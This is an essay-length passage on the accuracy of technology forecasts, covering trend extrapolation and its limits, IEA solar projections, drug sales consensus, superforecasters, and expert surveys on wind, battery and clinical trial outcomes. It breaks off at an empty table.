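Sometimes a trend does run into a physical limit. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the electrical capacitance its circuits must charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Each generation of chips shrank the width of a transistor by a factor of about 1.4, which halved its area. Engineers also cut the voltage and raised the clock speed by the same factor. C fell by a factor of 1.4, V² halved and f rose by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor used half the power in half the area. Chips became 40% faster without producing more heat per square millimetre.

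By the mid-2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, a smaller transistor running another 40% faster would have used as much power as before in half the area, doubling the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

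A trend model would have missed the stall in chip clock speeds. Intel's fastest chip ran at 0.2 GHz in 1996 and at just under 4 GHz in late 2004, a drift of about +0.37 a year in natural logs. Ten more years at that rate gives about 150 GHz in 2014, about 24 times Intel's record speed of 2024. The error formula would not have shown the risk either, because it is based on the size of past deviations from the trend, and the limit on clock speed had not yet affected the data.

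Coal-fired electricity has a different kind of limit, because Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of its cost, and the price of coal has no downward trend. Suppose the other 60% fell by 10% a year. The total would fall by 6% in the first year but by only about 1.5% a year by year 20, and it could never go below 40% of where it started. Burning coal more efficiently would help only a little. Typical plants turn about a third of the heat into electricity, so even doubling that share would only halve the fuel bill.

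For chips and coal, someone could name the quantity that was running out and measure how close it was to the limit. Albert Yu, for example, had listed power as an obstacle in 1996. Way and colleagues know of no evidence behind the solar floors, which turned out to be imaginary. A practitioner's knowledge should improve a trend forecast by helping to tell real limits from imaginary ones. But naming an obstacle isn't enough, because practitioners know of many, such as the battery engineer's cracking layer, and they or their rivals solve most of them.

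### New methods

Trends can also break because progress suddenly speeds up, as it did in DNA sequencing. Of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing has both the largest drift (−0.84) and the largest noise (0.83).

The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $7 million in late 2007, a fall of roughly 35% a year. Extending that trend gives a little over $1 million for 2011. The actual cost in late 2011 was under $8,000, more than a hundred times lower and far outside any range the error formula would have given. Around the start of 2008, the large sequencing centres switched from a method that read relatively few DNA fragments at a time to machines that read millions in parallel.

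Trend models fitted just after the switch were much too optimistic, even though those fitted before it had been much too pessimistic. At the pace of 2007–2011, a genome would have cost about $50 by 2014. Instead, the cost fell by only about a quarter from 2011 to 2014, because the centres had already made most of the savings from switching.

Farmer and Lafond accept that such breaks happen. Their data contain several, and their backtest errors include the effects. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is more reassuring for someone who forecasts 50 technologies and can tolerate a few bad misses than for someone who has to be right about one.

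### Measures with a ceiling

Some measures cannot keep rising. Suppose AI systems score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, in four successive years. A straight line gives 100% next year and an impossible 120% the year after. Forecasters usually deal with this by fitting an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

share = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

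L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the curve rises, and t₀ is the year it reaches half of L. The same curve describes how a new product spreads, since no more than 100% of households can own one.

An S-curve levels off at a ceiling, so it avoids forecasting impossible scores, but early data cannot show where that ceiling is. Early on, the curve is almost exactly exponential, L × e^(k(t − t₀)), where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by 0.69/k years gives virtually the same early numbers. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the energy transition, also finds biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves.

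Benchmark scores have a maximum, so they can level off near the top while the technology keeps improving. Systems that score 97% and 98% may differ greatly in ability, and if 2% of the answer key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 98%. Once scores flatten near the top, a forecaster needs a harder test to continue the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond noted, when they tried the method on production, that deployment is more likely than cost to depart from its trend. They also extrapolated solar energy's growth, without giving an error range, and reached 20% of world energy consumption by 2027. In 2026 solar was still far below that share, even though panels had become much cheaper.

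### Inputs that slow down

A trend in performance often depends on a trend in something else, such as money, researchers or computing power. Progress in AI has relied partly on rapid growth in the number and speed of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT sharply increased demand for chips, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

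Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted 36-fold growth in quarterly additions, compared with about sixfold at the later rate. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026 did not include sales of its newest chips.

The leading AI companies could face their own slowdown later. Their computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of all AI chips, and Epoch AI points out that a share can't grow forever. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and one company's share doubles every year from 10%, its computing power grows fivefold a year until it holds 80% of the world's chips. After that, it can grow hardly faster than the total. Making the total grow faster would be expensive, because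 spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

An analyst could not see the change in trend coming from the company's own record. Anticipating it would require forecasting the inputs separately, and each of those forecasts would have its own errors.

### Which trend to extend

The choice of trend can matter more than the formula. Epoch AI has several estimates of the growth of computing for AI, and all of them may be correct. It found that the total capacity of AI chips had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. It also found that the record for the most computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in electrical power. The last column of the table shows where each rate would lead after three years.

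| Measure | Growth per year | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| New chip capacity per quarter, 2023 rate | 6× | 216× |
| Total chip capacity since 2022 | 3.3× | 36× |
| Largest data centre, computing | 3.3× | 35× |
| New chip capacity per quarter, rate since 2024 | 2.5× | 16× |
| Largest data centre, electrical power | 2.3× | 12× |

The largest figure in this table is 18 times the smallest, so a company raising money and a critic warning of a bubble could each pick a line from it and truthfully say they were only extending the data.

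A trend forecast depends on the years it is fitted to as well as on the measure. Solar costs rose in the mid-2000s because of supply shortages, so an analyst who fitted only those years would have forecast flat or rising costs just before a decade in which they fell by 15% a year. The forecast also depends on the unit. Televisions improved greatly while their prices fell, so a trend in the price of "a television" understates the progress. A kilowatt-hour of electricity avoids this problem because it is the same product every year.

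No method of extending trends by formula is generally accepted as the best, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews 25 such studies, selected from 5,498 search results, and notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Newer methods that add machine learning have not yet been shown to be better.

Trend forecasts also involve judgement when the forecaster chooses which line to use. Farmer and Lafond applied one rule to every technology and starting year, so nobody could pick a convenient line. The accuracy they measured does not carry over to a line that a forecaster chooses after comparing several. Executives and practitioners can make that choice as easily as analysts.

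### Technologies that left no data

A serious objection to all these backtests is that they cover only technologies that survived long enough to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, so a product that companies abandoned after four years could not qualify, however promising its early trend. Lafond and colleagues took most of their examples from earlier publications, and they say their sample is probably strongly biased.

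The size of the bias is hard to know, but comparing Farmer and Lafond's collection with technologies in general gives a clue. Way and colleagues believe that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture, for instance, is no cheaper after 50 years of commercial use. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, 53 of 66 technologies (80%) had improved significantly.

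Another weakness of their selection is that they used the whole record, including the years they were about to forecast, to decide which technologies were improving. Suppose a product's price fell for six years and then stalled for fifteen. A forecaster at the end of the sixth year would have predicted further falls and been badly wrong, but the product might fail the test for improvement and be left out of the backtest, so the error would not be counted.

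Suppose 100 young technologies have each become cheaper for five years, and companies then abandon 40 of them while the other 60 continue as before. A backtest of a trend formula can use only those 60. If the formula gives a 4% chance that a technology will be no cheaper in ten years, that may be right for the survivors. But for a forecaster who can't yet tell which technologies will survive, the chance of ending up without a cheaper product is about 42%.

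Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with half of the technologies removed at random, and the errors grew in the same way, so no small group of technologies drives the result. This test can't detect bias from technologies that never entered the collection. A better defence is that the formula does not assume improvement. For nuclear power, one of the 13 technologies Farmer and Lafond left out, the fitted drift is +0.13 a year, so a trend model would have forecast rising costs. For coal, it would have forecast no change, with a wide range.

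The objection therefore weakens as a technology ages. By 2013 solar panels had more than 30 years of data, so their survival was settled and only their pace of progress was in doubt. Way and colleagues say that where data are sparse or missing, forecasters may have to turn to expert elicitation (structured interviews or surveys), even though its record is worse. In 1958, when solar cells first powered a satellite, there was hardly any price data, so the people who made the cells had better grounds for a forecast than anyone fitting a trend.

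## Outside analysts who forecast by judgement

The modellers who set a minimum cost for solar power overrode a formula with their own judgement. Other outside analysts, including public agency staff, market researchers and superforecasters, use judgement from the start.

Most outside analysts start from a base rate or last year's figure, adjust it for what they have read, compare the result with their colleagues' forecasts, and revise it a little when there is news. This works well for quantities that change slowly. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer examined every edition of the World Energy Outlook, the IEA's annual report, from 1993 to 2022. They write in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it greatly underestimated solar power.

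### Why caution can pay

Governments founded the IEA in 1974, after an oil crisis, and still oversee it. Its staff can defend a projection based on existing laws more easily than a guess about future ones. Market researchers sell forecasts to companies and investors, who can compare one firm's forecast with another's. A firm whose forecast is far from the rest has to explain the difference long before anyone knows who was right.

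Suppose an analyst sees a 60% chance that companies will install 200 GW of solar capacity next year and a 40% chance that they will install 120 GW, the figure all her rivals are publishing. If she publishes 200, she gains one client if she is right and loses three if she is wrong, because she alone made the mistake. On average she loses 0.6 clients (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3). If she publishes 120, she keeps the clients she has, because nobody drops her for a mistake that every firm made, so she publishes 120 even though she thinks 200 is more likely.

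Small revisions also protect an analyst's reputation. If she raises her forecast from 120 to 200, she admits that last year's was badly wrong, but if she raises it to 135, she looks like she is keeping up with the news. An analyst who uses all her information can't predict which way she will revise next, because if she could, she would already have made that revision. If up and down are equally likely, ten upward revisions in a row happen by chance about once in 1,000 times, so a run like that suggests that each revision was too small.

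Superforecasters have less reason to be cautious, because they qualify by Brier score, and forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe.

### The IEA's solar projections

Each World Energy Outlook contains several scenarios. The central one, whose name has changed over the years, broadly assumes that governments carry out the policies they have adopted or firmly planned and add no others. The table compares the central scenarios of several editions with what companies later installed.

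| Edition | Projection for solar power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 77 GW in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW |
| 2010 | About 85 GW in total by 2017 | 402 GW |
| 2010 | 294 GW in total by 2030 | About 303 GW by the end of 2016 |
| 2015 | 34 GW added per year on average | 99 GW added in 2017 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |

*Solar Generation 6* (2010) includes the 2009 projection and uses the agency's scenario as a baseline for its own. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) makes the comparison for 2017, and the 2030 figure comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The last two projections are in Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

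The 2025 count of 605 GW is the IEA's own, from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 511 GW, according to pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026), and the industry body SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The highest count is 30% above the lowest, but the projections missed by far more.

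The errors also follow the same pattern. In the 2009 scenario, yearly additions fell from 7.3 GW in 2009 to 4.1 GW in 2015. In later editions, the agency raised the starting figure each year because installations had grown, but kept assuming that yearly additions would stop growing. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, discusses a well-known chart of this pattern by his colleague Auke Hoekstra.

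A modest error in a growth rate compounds into a very large one over a decade. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, reports that the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, and that it grew by 38% a year on average. Over ten years, capacity grows nearly sixfold at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%.

### The agency's reply

The IEA rejects this way of judging it. It wrote in the questions and answers accompanying *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020) that the report "is not, and has never been, a forecast". The agency bases its central scenario on current plans and does not try to guess how governments will change them. Solar power grew faster than projected because governments then adopted stronger policies, as China did after 2007. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) repeats that none of the agency's scenarios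 is a forecast.

This is a fair defence up to a point. A projection that assumes policies will stay the same is wrong only if they do and the outcome still differs. Creutzig also thinks that policy pushed solar much faster than anyone had expected, particularly in Germany and California. But someone who needs to know how much solar power there will be has to assume something about future policy. Assuming that governments will do nothing new is also a guess, and it was a poor one after they had done more than several editions assumed.

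A stronger objection, from Koomey, is that the scenarios make little sense even if policy stays the same. If companies add 100 GW a year for 20 years to an initial 400 GW, total capacity grows sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings. At the historical rate of 20–25% per doubling, the cost of panels would fall by about half. It is hard to see why people would buy no more panels a year at half the price. He suspects that the agency's model limits how much solar power a grid can take, which would resemble the cost floors in other energy models.

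The agency's more ambitious scenarios, which assume strong climate policy, were also too low. Its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 had yearly solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, according to Lopez and his colleagues. By SolarPower Europe's count, the world added more than that in 2025.

The IEA also publishes five-year outlooks that it does call forecasts. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* describes how sharply the agency raised them by 2022. Part of that increase was a response to new policies after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were careless. The agency did well in 2025, when it forecast almost 600 GW of new solar capacity for that year, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, but it published that forecast in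 October, when most of the year had passed.

Some critics think the errors are political. The economist Claudia Kemfert told DW that the agency had underestimated the cost of nuclear and fossil energy, and that those industries gain when renewables look expensive. The 2010 edition did overestimate nuclear capacity, putting it at 470 GW by the end of 2017, when the real figure was 353 GW. Sven Teske, an energy researcher, said he had heard unofficially that somebody "basically dictated" how much nuclear power went into the scenarios. This is hearsay, and Teske had worked on Greenpeace's rival scenarios. His later review, summarised in the University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020*, found a tilt towards fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture over two decades.

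The IEA has also been far too hopeful about solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to collect heat and make electricity from it. In 2009–10 it expected 147 GW of them by 2020, but when it revised that projection a few years later the world had 4 GW, according to Carbon Brief. Some of the agency's critics now want lower forecasts for clean energy. American critics have called its central scenario "disconnected from reality" because it includes policies that are not yet in force, Carbon Brief reports. The Outlook again includes a scenario that counts only policies already in law. In the 2025 edition, that scenario had solar additions staying near 540 GW a year until 2035, according to Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030*.

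### Campaigners and market researchers

*Solar Generation 6* was written mainly by a European solar industry association and Greenpeace, both of which wanted solar power to succeed. They had published such scenarios since 2001, and these were mostly too low as well. The first edition projected 2.2 GW of installations in 2009, and the actual figure was 7.2 GW. The report says the market had beaten its predictions every year, but its own table shows two exceptions. The 2006 edition projected 1.9 GW for 2006 and 2.5 GW for 2007, but only 1.5 GW and 2.4 GW were installed.

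The 2010 edition was much more accurate. Its most ambitious scenario, which assumed that governments would strengthen their support, projected 688 GW in place by 2020, compared with about 710–770 GW in reality. Its projection of 135 GW of additions in 2020 was almost exactly right. But it then repeated the IEA's mistake of projecting almost no growth in annual additions, with 137 GW added in 2030 for a total of 1,845 GW. The real total had reached about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

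Motherboard's *Guess who accurately predicted the explosion of the clean energy market* quotes a 2015 report that found only the most aggressive projections, such as Greenpeace's, to be close to accurate. The finding is correct, but it's weak evidence of forecasting skill. Greenpeace's 2010 edition also had a middle scenario of 345 GW for 2020, very different from its most aggressive one. A campaign group that hopes for rapid growth will look far-sighted whenever growth is rapid. The same optimism made its solar thermal projection too high when that technology stalled.

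Market researchers, whose clients pay for accuracy, could not say they were only describing current policy. In 2019 BloombergNEF forecast that companies would install 124–157 GW of solar in 2021, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. By late 2021 it had raised the range to 160–209 GW. Wood Mackenzie had expected yearly installations to level off at 120–125 GW through 2024, but companies installed 593 GW that year.

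The IEA, the solar industry, Greenpeace and two research firms all expected growth to level off too early. Political bias can't explain this, because they wanted different things. They may have anchored on one another's numbers. They may also have doubted that anything could keep growing by 38% a year, which is natural because such growth always ends. In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. That is 600 GW a year over six calendar years, almost exactly what companies installed in 2025. After more than twenty years, a flat forecast may now be right, since growth slowed to 12% in 2025 and SolarPower Europe expects a dip in 2026.

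### Forecasts of drug sales

Analysts at investment banks forecast how much new drugs will sell, and the banks' clients use the average forecast, or "consensus", to value drug companies. Cha, Rifai and Sarraf (2013), in a short article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, compared consensus forecasts with the drugs' actual sales in their best year. Their data included 1,700 forecasts for 260 drugs, according to Tataru (2020), in *Commercial pharma forecasts are surprisingly inaccurate*.

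*Spread the wings of uncertainty*, a forum post with long extracts from the article, reports that more than 60% of the forecasts missed actual peak sales by over 40%. The median forecast was within 4%, so the errors went in both directions. Forecasts from the year before launch were off by 71%, and they improved by only a few percentage points at a time as sales data arrived, according to Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts*. Tataru reports that they were still off by 45% six years after launch. StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2013) reports that analysts did no better with later drugs of a given type than with the first, even though they had a similar product for comparison.

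Because these errors are percentages of actual peak sales, overestimates look worse than underestimates. A forecast of $2.6 billion for a drug that peaks at $1 billion is 160% too high, while a forecast of $1 billion for a drug that peaks at $2.6 billion is only 62% too low. Much of the 71% average error therefore comes from drugs that sold far less than forecast.

Averaging many forecasts should cancel out individual mistakes, but only if the analysts make different ones. If each analyst's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two analysts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

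σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten analysts' errors are independent, the correlation between them (ρ) is 0, and the typical error of the average forecast is 32% of a single analyst's. If ρ is 0.8, because the analysts read the same trial results and one another's reports, the figure is 91%, so the other nine analysts reduce the typical error by only 9%. Cha and his colleagues warned companies and investors not to take comfort from being close to the consensus.

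One reader of the forum post objected that these analysts have never had a reputation for accuracy or impartiality, and asked to see drug companies' internal forecasts instead. The objection is reasonable, because banks often want business from the companies their analysts cover, which gives the analysts a reason to be generous. L.E.K. Consulting's *Launch Monitor Lessons Learned* finds that about half of the drugs launched over 15 years sold at least 20% less than the consensus forecast before launch. This is hard to reconcile with a median error of 4%, though the two samples cover different drugs and years. There is better evidence that the analysts' errors vary widely than that they are generally optimistic.

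### The mobile-phone forecast made for AT&T

According to a popular story, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones there would be by 2000, and stayed out of the market after McKinsey forecast 900,000. Accounts differ on whether the forecast covered the United States or the whole world. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey made it in 1980 and meant subscribers in the United States, where there were 109 million by 2000. According to So What?, a newsletter, it covered phones worldwide. The newsletter adds that 900,000 people were subscribing every three days in 1999, which suggests that its version of the story dates from about then, almost two decades after the forecast.

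Neither account includes McKinsey's report, and the forecast can't be scored without knowing whether it covered one country or all of them. The claim that AT&T simply chose to stay out of the mobile business because of the report is also doubtful, since the legal settlement that broke up AT&T in 1984 gave that business to the regional phone companies that split from it. The story may be true in some form, but it shouldn't count as evidence about outside analysts.

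Early in 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of the phone company Telephone and Data Systems, said that the American cellular market would "grow to over 2 million subscribers" by the end of the century, according to RCR Wireless. Fewer than 50,000 people had signed up at the time, and his forecast seemed boastful. RCR Wireless reports that the market, launched in October 1983, passed 1 million subscribers within four years and 13 million after a decade. Porter's figure implied growth of about 26% a year, but the actual rate was about 62%. He worked for a company selling the service, so this was an executive's forecast, and it was far too cautious. The outside experts Fortune interviewed in 1984 were enthusiastic, according to its *When cell phones were a hot new industry* (2020). They talked of a national network and of taking a phone from New York to Washington, though the magazine warned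 that prices might not fall.

### How superforecasters are selected

The first superforecasters came from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of volunteers estimated probabilities for about 500 questions, mostly about politics, conflict and economics, such as whether a country would leave the euro. After each year the project picked the 2% with the best scores, called them superforecasters and put them in teams of their own.

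With so many volunteers, some would reach the top 2% by luck. If luck were the only factor, about 2% of the superforecasters would have stayed at the top the next year, but about 70% did. This figure reflects more than individual skill, because working in teams with other good forecasters also helped them.

Superforecasters usually start with the outside view, break a question into parts, and compare reasons with teammates. Like agencies, they revise often and in small steps. This suits a question about an election four months away, where most news matters only a little, but it is harmful when the first estimate is far off, as theirs was for the Covid-19 vaccine.

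### Whether the skill carries over to technology

The tournament questions looked between about a month and a year ahead. Over that period, assuming that things will stay roughly as they are is a good starting point, even for a fast-changing technology. The same assumption can ruin a long forecast. Solar capacity grew by 38% a year, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have been 28% too low after one year and 96% too low after ten. The tournament had no ten-year questions that would have exposed this error. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' forecasts of politics and economics were close to chance about five years out.

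Superforecasters also learn from quick results. Someone who answers a hundred questions a year can soon check whether the events she gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, but she can't check a forecast about 2040 until then. AI Impacts' review of the Good Judgment Project lists past accuracy in the same broad domain as the best predictor of accuracy. A good record on elections therefore suggests that a forecaster will do well on other election questions, but it doesn't show that she can judge whether engineers will solve a problem with a battery.

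There are still reasons to expect some of the skill to carry over. Tournament questions covered many subjects in which the volunteers had no training, so their skill was partly general, including weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence. They have no product to sell or member governments to satisfy. They can also use a trend model, ask a practitioner, or split a long question into short ones. A superforecaster asked in 2010 about solar power in 2020 might have done no better than the IEA. If she had been asked every January about the next twelve months, she would have seen that her errors all ran in the same direction and could have improved her score by correcting them.

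## Energy costs and drug trials: rival forecasts of the same outcomes

A forecaster's past errors don't show whether someone else would have done better. Judging that requires rival forecasts of the same quantity, which researchers have collected for the cost of energy technologies and for clinical trials. Energy experts mostly underestimated how fast costs would fall, while the people running trials were too optimistic about their trials.

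### Six energy technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert forecasts against trend models. Each expert had given a middle estimate and a range. For the same technologies, the team ran four trend models from various past years, each using either Wright's law or Moore's law. They then compared all the forecasts, none of which was for more than ten years ahead, with costs in 2019.

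CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* lists the six technologies as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser. Each forecast range ran from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so about nine in ten ranges should have contained the actual 2019 cost. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' ranges did so much more often than the experts'. The models' middle estimates were also closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies.

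Both methods underestimated progress in five of the six technologies, giving middle estimates higher than the actual cost. The exception was probably nuclear power, whose cost has risen over most of its history.

Five out of six could be chance, because a fair coin lands heads at least five times in six tosses about 11% of the time. The six results are also not independent, since two concern wind turbines, two concern electrolysers, and all six technologies went through the same years of climate policy. Laura Diaz Anadon, the senior researcher, warns that the study covers one period and a set of related technologies, and her team does not claim that models will beat experts everywhere.

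A forecaster can always capture the outcome by giving a wide enough range. Suppose an expert forecasts that a panel will cost $0.90 to $1.10 a watt and a model gives a range of $0.30 to $2.00. If the price turns out to be $0.50, only the model's range contains it, but a range from one cent to $100 would have contained it too. The models' middle estimates were also closer to the outcomes than the experts' were, so their advantage did not come from width alone.

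Meng's team thinks costs fell faster than forecast because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. That would explain why both methods overestimated costs. An expert who has watched an industry for twenty years may expect costs to keep falling at the old rate, much as a trend model projects.

The two methods also gave different forecasts for 2030 when Meng and colleagues applied them to ten technologies. The experts' ranges were again generally narrower. The models forecast lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. A modular technology is one that factories make in large numbers of small identical units, such as solar panels but not nuclear reactors. The experts seem to expect technologies to improve at more similar rates than the technologies' past records suggest.

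### Two surveys of wind experts

Researchers led by Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, surveyed wind power specialists in 2015 and 2020. In the first survey, 163 specialists forecast the cost of electricity from a typical wind farm. They gave a middle figure and, like the finance chiefs, a low figure that the cost had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had the same chance of exceeding. The second survey was similar and had 140 respondents.

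Five years after the first survey, actual costs were already below a typical expert's low estimate. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) describes virtually all forecasts from around 2015 as wrong. The table shows what happened.

| | Onshore wind | Offshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, 2014–2019 | 28–36% | 28–49% |
| Fall per doubling of capacity, 2014–2019 | 35–46% | 14–33% |
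| Earlier trend per doubling | 10–20% fall | Little history, with some costs rising |
| Experts' 2020 forecast for 2050, compared with their 2015 forecast | 43% lower | 54% lower |

Extending the past trend would have missed onshore wind costs by about as much as the typical expert did. It would probably have done worse for offshore wind, since some studies found that costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, and a formula would have projected further rises. The experts at least foresaw that costs would start to fall. People who know the industry can sometimes anticipate such a turning point, which a trend model cannot.

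The experts also understood why costs would fall. In 2015 they named larger turbines as the most important reason, and they expected the typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 megawatts in 2030. By 2019 it had reached 7 megawatts, so 47% of the expected growth had happened in 31% of the time, about one and a half times the pace they had forecast.

The rest of the error came largely from causes outside engineering. Governments had begun to award contracts by auction, which forced developers to cut their prices, and interest rates and steel prices fell. The organisers had told respondents to ignore economic conditions such as interest rates and steel prices, so respondents can't fairly be blamed for missing those falls. But allowing for interest rates and materials would have closed only a small part of the gap for onshore wind.

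The researchers also found no link between accuracy and the type of organisation a respondent worked for, such as a company, university or government body. For onshore wind, people who knew whole wind farms were more accurate than specialists in components, and those who knew several regions were more accurate than those who knew one. For offshore wind, a small group whom the organisers had identified in advance as leading experts did better than other respondents. People who had forecast lower costs and given wider ranges also did well, but costs fell so steeply that optimistic forecasts were bound to score well.

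Where experts work can still affect their forecasts, even when it doesn't predict their accuracy. In three surveys of nuclear specialists in the United States and Europe, industry experts forecast 2030 costs 32% higher than academics did, and officials forecast them 14% higher, after adjusting for other differences between the experts and the surveys. So people in the industry are not always more optimistic than outsiders, and those in nuclear power have good reason for caution.

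Wind experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half what experts surveyed in 2015 had forecast. The difference came mostly from a lower starting point, since experts in both surveys expected costs to fall by roughly similar percentages from then on. Similarly, the IEA kept raising its starting figure for solar power without changing the shape of its projection.

Costs then turned out higher than forecast. Clean Air Task Force (2023) describes failed auctions and cancelled offshore wind projects in Britain and the United States, and moderate increases in the cost of solar power and onshore wind. It blames planners who relied on a single optimistic forecast, and recommends that they also plan for costs that fall only a little or rise. Someone who had cut the 2020 forecasts by another third, having concluded from the 2015 survey that wind experts always underestimate progress,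 would have had a worse forecast than the experts.

### Why energy experts hold back

Ajay Gambhir, a climate researcher at Imperial College London, compared forecasts made in 2014 of the cost of offshore wind with the actual cost, and found that it had fallen faster than any of them predicted. He told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much. An 80% fall in ten years is a fall of about 15% a year. An expert who would happily defend the yearly rate may hesitate to forecast the total, and give a smaller figure that sounds more sensible.

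Expert forecasts of battery prices were even worse. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a paper on electric trucks, draws on a database of 1,100 expert forecasts. On average, they put the price of a battery pack at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. The paper instead recommends a learning curve, in which the price falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and forecasts $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

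That forecast involves more judgement than it seems to. If the price falls 28% with each doubling of production, going from $100 to $27 takes four doublings. The paper also reports that production has been growing by 60% a year. At that pace, four doublings would take about six years, and the price would reach $27 around 2030. The $27 figure for 2050 therefore makes sense only if growth slows sharply. Someone has to judge when that will happen, and the experts have forecast it no better than they have forecast price.

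The choice of learning curve also takes judgement. *The structure of technological learning*, a paper on electrolysers, finds that equally defensible versions of the method can give substantially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. Suppose the world has built 3 GW of one kind of electrolyser and 1 GW of a newer kind, and companies now add 3 GW of the newer kind. Suppose also that its cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. If only capacity of the newer kind counts, it has doubled twice, from 1 GW to 4 GW, and the cost falls to 64% of its starting level. If all electrolysers count, capacity has grown from 4 GW to 7 GW, and the cost falls only to 84%.

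### Asking experts something else

If experts judge costs badly, one remedy is to have them consider more factors. Some researchers have proposed a method in which technical specialists and people who know about policy and the adoption of new products take turns revising a forecast. In a small pilot of part of the method, they briefed some forecasters on the political, economic and social factors that could affect a technology. Those forecasters gave wider ranges than people who received no help. Wider ranges would have improved the 2015 wind survey, but the pilot shows only that briefings make people less certain. It will take years to find out whether outcomes fall inside the wider ranges more often.

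Another remedy is to ask experts about a technology's components instead of its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much engineers have to customise it for each site. The researchers then base the forecast on how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. When they tried the method on solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

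This division of labour is sensible because a practitioner can tell, without imagining the world in 2040, whether a machine is simple and whether every customer needs a different one. She is bad at guessing the pace, but that can be taken from the historical record. The test was easier than a real forecast, though, because the researchers already knew how those three technologies had turned out. Anyone rating solar panels today knows that they became cheap and may rate them as simpler for that reason.

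### Investigators forecasting their own trials

A principal investigator, the doctor or scientist in charge of a clinical trial, has designed the trial, knows the treatment, and has to decide how many patients to recruit and by when. Hands-on knowledge should therefore help her forecast, if it helps anyone.

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) wrote to the investigators of 4,443 trials within about six months of each trial's registration in a public database. They asked for the probability that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close by the date in its registration. They received replies from 740 investigators, then waited for the trials to finish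 or miss their deadlines.

| | Significant benefit | Recruited all planned patients | Closed on time |
|---|---|---|---|
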